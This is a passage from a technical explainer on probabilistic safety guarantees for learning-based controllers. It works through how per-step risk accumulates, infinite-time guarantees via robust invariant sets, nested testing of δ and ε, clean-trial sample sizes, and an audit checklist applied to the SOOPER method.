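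If the uniform guarantee holds, the system has at least a 1 − q chance of staying in the set at each step, from any certified state. The probability of staying there for k steps is therefore at least (1 − q)ᵏ. The confidence remains 1 − δ because all the steps rely on the same data.

A larger q lets the method certify more states but weakens the guarantee quickly. These are the results for one of the paper's two-dimensional examples:

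| One-step limit q | Share of the safe region certified | Guaranteed safety over five steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.5% | 95.1% |
| 0.1 | 69.1% | 59.0% |
| 0.5 | 85.8% | 3.1% |

A worst-case method that allowed for every possible disturbance certified 45.4% of the region, but with no risk. In a jet engine model, neither approach certified any set, even with q = 0.99. For such cases, Wu, Wagner and colleagues offer a second method that needs the barrier condition to hold only on average over disturbances. Its guarantee is pointwise and covers one step.

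They suggest applying the one-step certificate again at each new state. This can warn an operator about the next step, but it does not limit the total risk. In one example, the certificate guarantees a 95.7% chance of safety for the next step. Even if that bound held at every state, it would guarantee only a 42% chance of staying safe over 20 steps.

Risk accumulates over every step of every episode, and 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each add up to 100,000 steps. If the failure budget allows 5% for chance, q has to be about 0.0000005. With 15 parameters and δ = 5%, the formula then requires about 70 million disturbance samples.

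### What an infinite-time claim requires

For any positive q, (1 − q)ᵏ falls towards zero as k grows, so this bound can't show that a system stays safe forever. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) prove in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* that such a claim is possible only if the safe region contains a robust invariant set, which is a set of states that no possible disturbance can make the system leave. Without such a set, the probability of staying safe forever is zero from every starting state.

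The proof starts from the state with the highest probability of staying safe forever, assuming this probability is above zero. This maximum is the average of the possible next states' probabilities of staying safe forever. None of them can exceed the maximum, so almost all must equal it. With probability one, the system therefore stays among the states that have this maximum. Even a rare disturbance can't push it out, because if one did, all sufficiently similar ones would too, and together they would have a positive probability, contradicting the previous step.

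This argument assumes that the dynamics are continuous, that the safe region is closed and bounded, and that the disturbances are independent and come from a known bounded range, every part of which has positive probability. Gaussian noise violates the last assumption because it is unbounded. If the noise can push a robot out of a bounded region from every state in it with at least some fixed positive probability, the robot will eventually leave.

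Risk stops accumulating once a robot enters a robust invariant set. If the corridor beside the drop leads to a room with solid walls, a robot with a 2% risk per step has a 66.8% probability of reaching the room safely after 20 steps. This is also its probability of staying safe forever.

Wu, Ong and Xue therefore divide the problem into two parts. They first compute a robust invariant set from the dynamics and the range of disturbances, without using any samples. They then use samples to certify other states from which the system can reach this set safely. For this they need a function h that grows by at least a factor g > 1 at each successful step outside the set. If h starts at h₀ and cannot exceed H there, the system must arrive within

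k = ⌊log_g(H/h₀)⌋ + 1

successful steps. With g = 1.1 and H/h₀ = 2, k is 8. For q = 0.03, the probability of staying safe forever is then at least 0.97⁸ = 78.4%.

In the paper's first example, the robust invariant set covers 10% of the safe region. With q = 0.03 and 99.9% confidence, the method guarantees at least an 80% probability of staying safe forever from 42.8% of the safe region, and at least a 50% probability from 74.2% of it. From one starting state, the system needs at most two successful steps to reach the invariant set, so the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is 0.97² = 94.09%. The earlier finite-time bound falls to 4.8% after 100 steps.

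Samples cannot replace knowledge of the range of disturbances, because a single gust outside the assumed range could push the system out of the supposedly invariant set. The probabilities must also stay the same over time, so the result does not cover a motor that wears out.

A learner that runs forever faces the same problem across episodes. If every episode has the same positive risk, independently of the others, a failure will eventually happen. The total risk stays bounded if the learner eventually switches to a policy without risk, or if the risk limits εₙ shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. For example, limits of 0.05 × 6/(π²n²) start at 3.0% and fall to 0.0003% by episode 100. Chance then adds at most 5 percentage points to the failure probability over any number of episodes.

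### Testing δ and ε in two loops

A test of a nested guarantee needs two loops because δ and ε describe different repetitions.

The outer loop repeats the learning process in the same environment, each time with fresh data and a new random seed. The inner loop freezes the policies from each training run and runs each one for many new episodes. A training run counts as bad if any policy that the guarantee covers has a trajectory risk above ε. A training run without accidents may still be bad, since a policy with a 20% risk gets through a single episode safely 80% of the time.

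GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) provide a thorough example of the inner loop in *CORE-RL*. They trained one policy with each of four algorithms on three simulated robot tasks, then ran each frozen policy for 10,000 independent episodes per test condition. An episode counted as a failure if the robot did not complete its task or exceeded its safety budget. Counting incomplete tasks as failures prevents a policy from looking safe by ending its episodes early. A policy passed if the upper confidence limit on its failure probability was at most 5%, at a 90% confidence level with a correction for testing several noise settings.

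On the car task, the policy produced by the TRPO-Lagrangian algorithm failed in 4.60% of episodes, with an upper limit of 5.10%, so it did not pass. On another task, the same algorithm produced a policy that failed in 2.87% of episodes and passed. Strong noise in its actions hardly changed this rate, but the same level of noise in both its actions and sensors raised it to 68%. A measured trajectory risk is therefore valid only for the conditions of the test.

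These tests provide no evidence about δ. GS and colleagues used a single random seed for each algorithm and task, so another training run could have produced a much worse policy.

The outer loop also has to keep the environment fixed if the guarantee is supposed to hold in every environment. Using a new environment for each run would measure only the average failure rate. In the SafeOpt tests with a norm bound that was too small, the average was low even though one function had far more unsafe runs than δ allowed. A better design repeats the outer loop separately in several difficult environments.

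### How many clean trials are enough

If n independent trials have no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. The same formula applies to training runs in the outer loop and to episodes in the inner loop.

| Trials without a failure | Failure probability ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% |
| 59 | above 5% |
| 299 | above 1% |
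| 2,995 | above 0.1% |
| 59,914 | above 0.005% |

Wendl and colleagues trained their real race car five times, which is a lot for hardware. Even if no run violated the constraint, this shows only that the failure rate per training run is below about 45%, at 95% confidence. In simulation, they also used five runs and typically estimated a policy's cost from 128 trajectories. If none of those trajectories failed, the policy's trajectory risk could still be as high as 2.3% at the same confidence level.

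A policy with a risk just above 1% has almost a 5% chance of getting through 299 episodes without a failure, so the inner loop will miss some bad training runs. To compensate, the outer loop needs 62 clean runs instead of 59 to support δ = 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a claim about only the final policy of each run would take 62 × 299 = 18,538 test episodes, while a claim about all 100 policies in each run would take about 1.9 million.

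A test that allows no failures also rejects many good policies. A policy with a 0.1% risk of failure per episode, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 episodes. To pass 95% of the time, it would need a risk of about 0.017%. With more episodes, the designer can allow some failures. In 10,000 episodes, a policy can fail up to 83 times and still have a 95% upper limit on its risk below 1%. A policy with a true risk of 0.5% would almost always pass this test.

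Both numbers may be faster to check in a simulator. If the transition probabilities are known and the state space is small, the backward recursion gives each policy's risk exactly and replaces the inner loop. The tester can also check directly whether each confidence set contains the true model.

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or a period of continuous operation. Suppose a team runs 30 episodes on each of ten days, and the condition of the floor that day determines whether all 30 are safe. The 300 clean episodes then contain only ten independent trials, and the upper limit is 26% instead of 1%. The survey also notes that clean trials do not show how a robot will perform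 under different conditions.

### Test episodes can cause the failures they measure

On a real robot, a test episode is as dangerous as any other episode with the same policy. To rule out a given level of risk, a test must include enough episodes that a failure would be likely at that level. If the true risk is exactly 1% per episode, a test of 299 episodes has a 95% chance of at least one failure, and about three failures are expected. If the limit and the true risk are both 0.005%, the test is longer, so the expected number is still about three.

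For a planned series of 1,000 episodes with ε = 0.00005, the test would be 60 times as long as the series. The operator would also have to include the test episodes in the failure budget. A claim of such a small risk therefore needs other evidence, such as a proof with well-supported assumptions, a simulator the team has checked against the real system, or measurements of how close each episode came to failure. A few hundred supervised real episodes can still reveal a large error in that evidence.

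### An audit checklist

The questions in the table apply to any published guarantee. The answers for SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, show how to use them.

| Question | Answer for SOOPER |
|---|---|
| What is random, and how often is it drawn? | The dynamics are unknown but fixed for the whole run. The start state is new in each episode and the noise at each step. |
| Does δ cover the whole run? | It covers the errors in the learned model over all episodes. The assumption about the safe prior policy has its own probability of 1 − δ, so the total could be 2δ unless both depend on the same event. |
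| What does the limit apply to? | It applies to the expected discounted cost. This becomes a trajectory risk only with a suitable cost function and a correction for discounting. |
| Does the limit hold given the past? | The theorem claims it for every episode, whatever the earlier data were, as long as the model's confidence sets are right. |
| Where do the constants come from, and did the experiments use them? | The theorem needs known Lipschitz constants and a norm bound. The experiments used an ensemble of neural networks instead of a model with proven error bounds. |
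| What is the total risk for the planned number of episodes? | If the limit is a trajectory risk of 1% and δ = 5%, the bound for 100 episodes is 68.4%. |
| How many independent training runs and test episodes support the claim? | There were five training runs per experiment, and typically 128 trajectories per estimate in simulation. |
| Which data collection does the guarantee leave out? | It does not cover the collection of data for the prior policy, which in one simulated experiment came from 2 million recorded transitions. |
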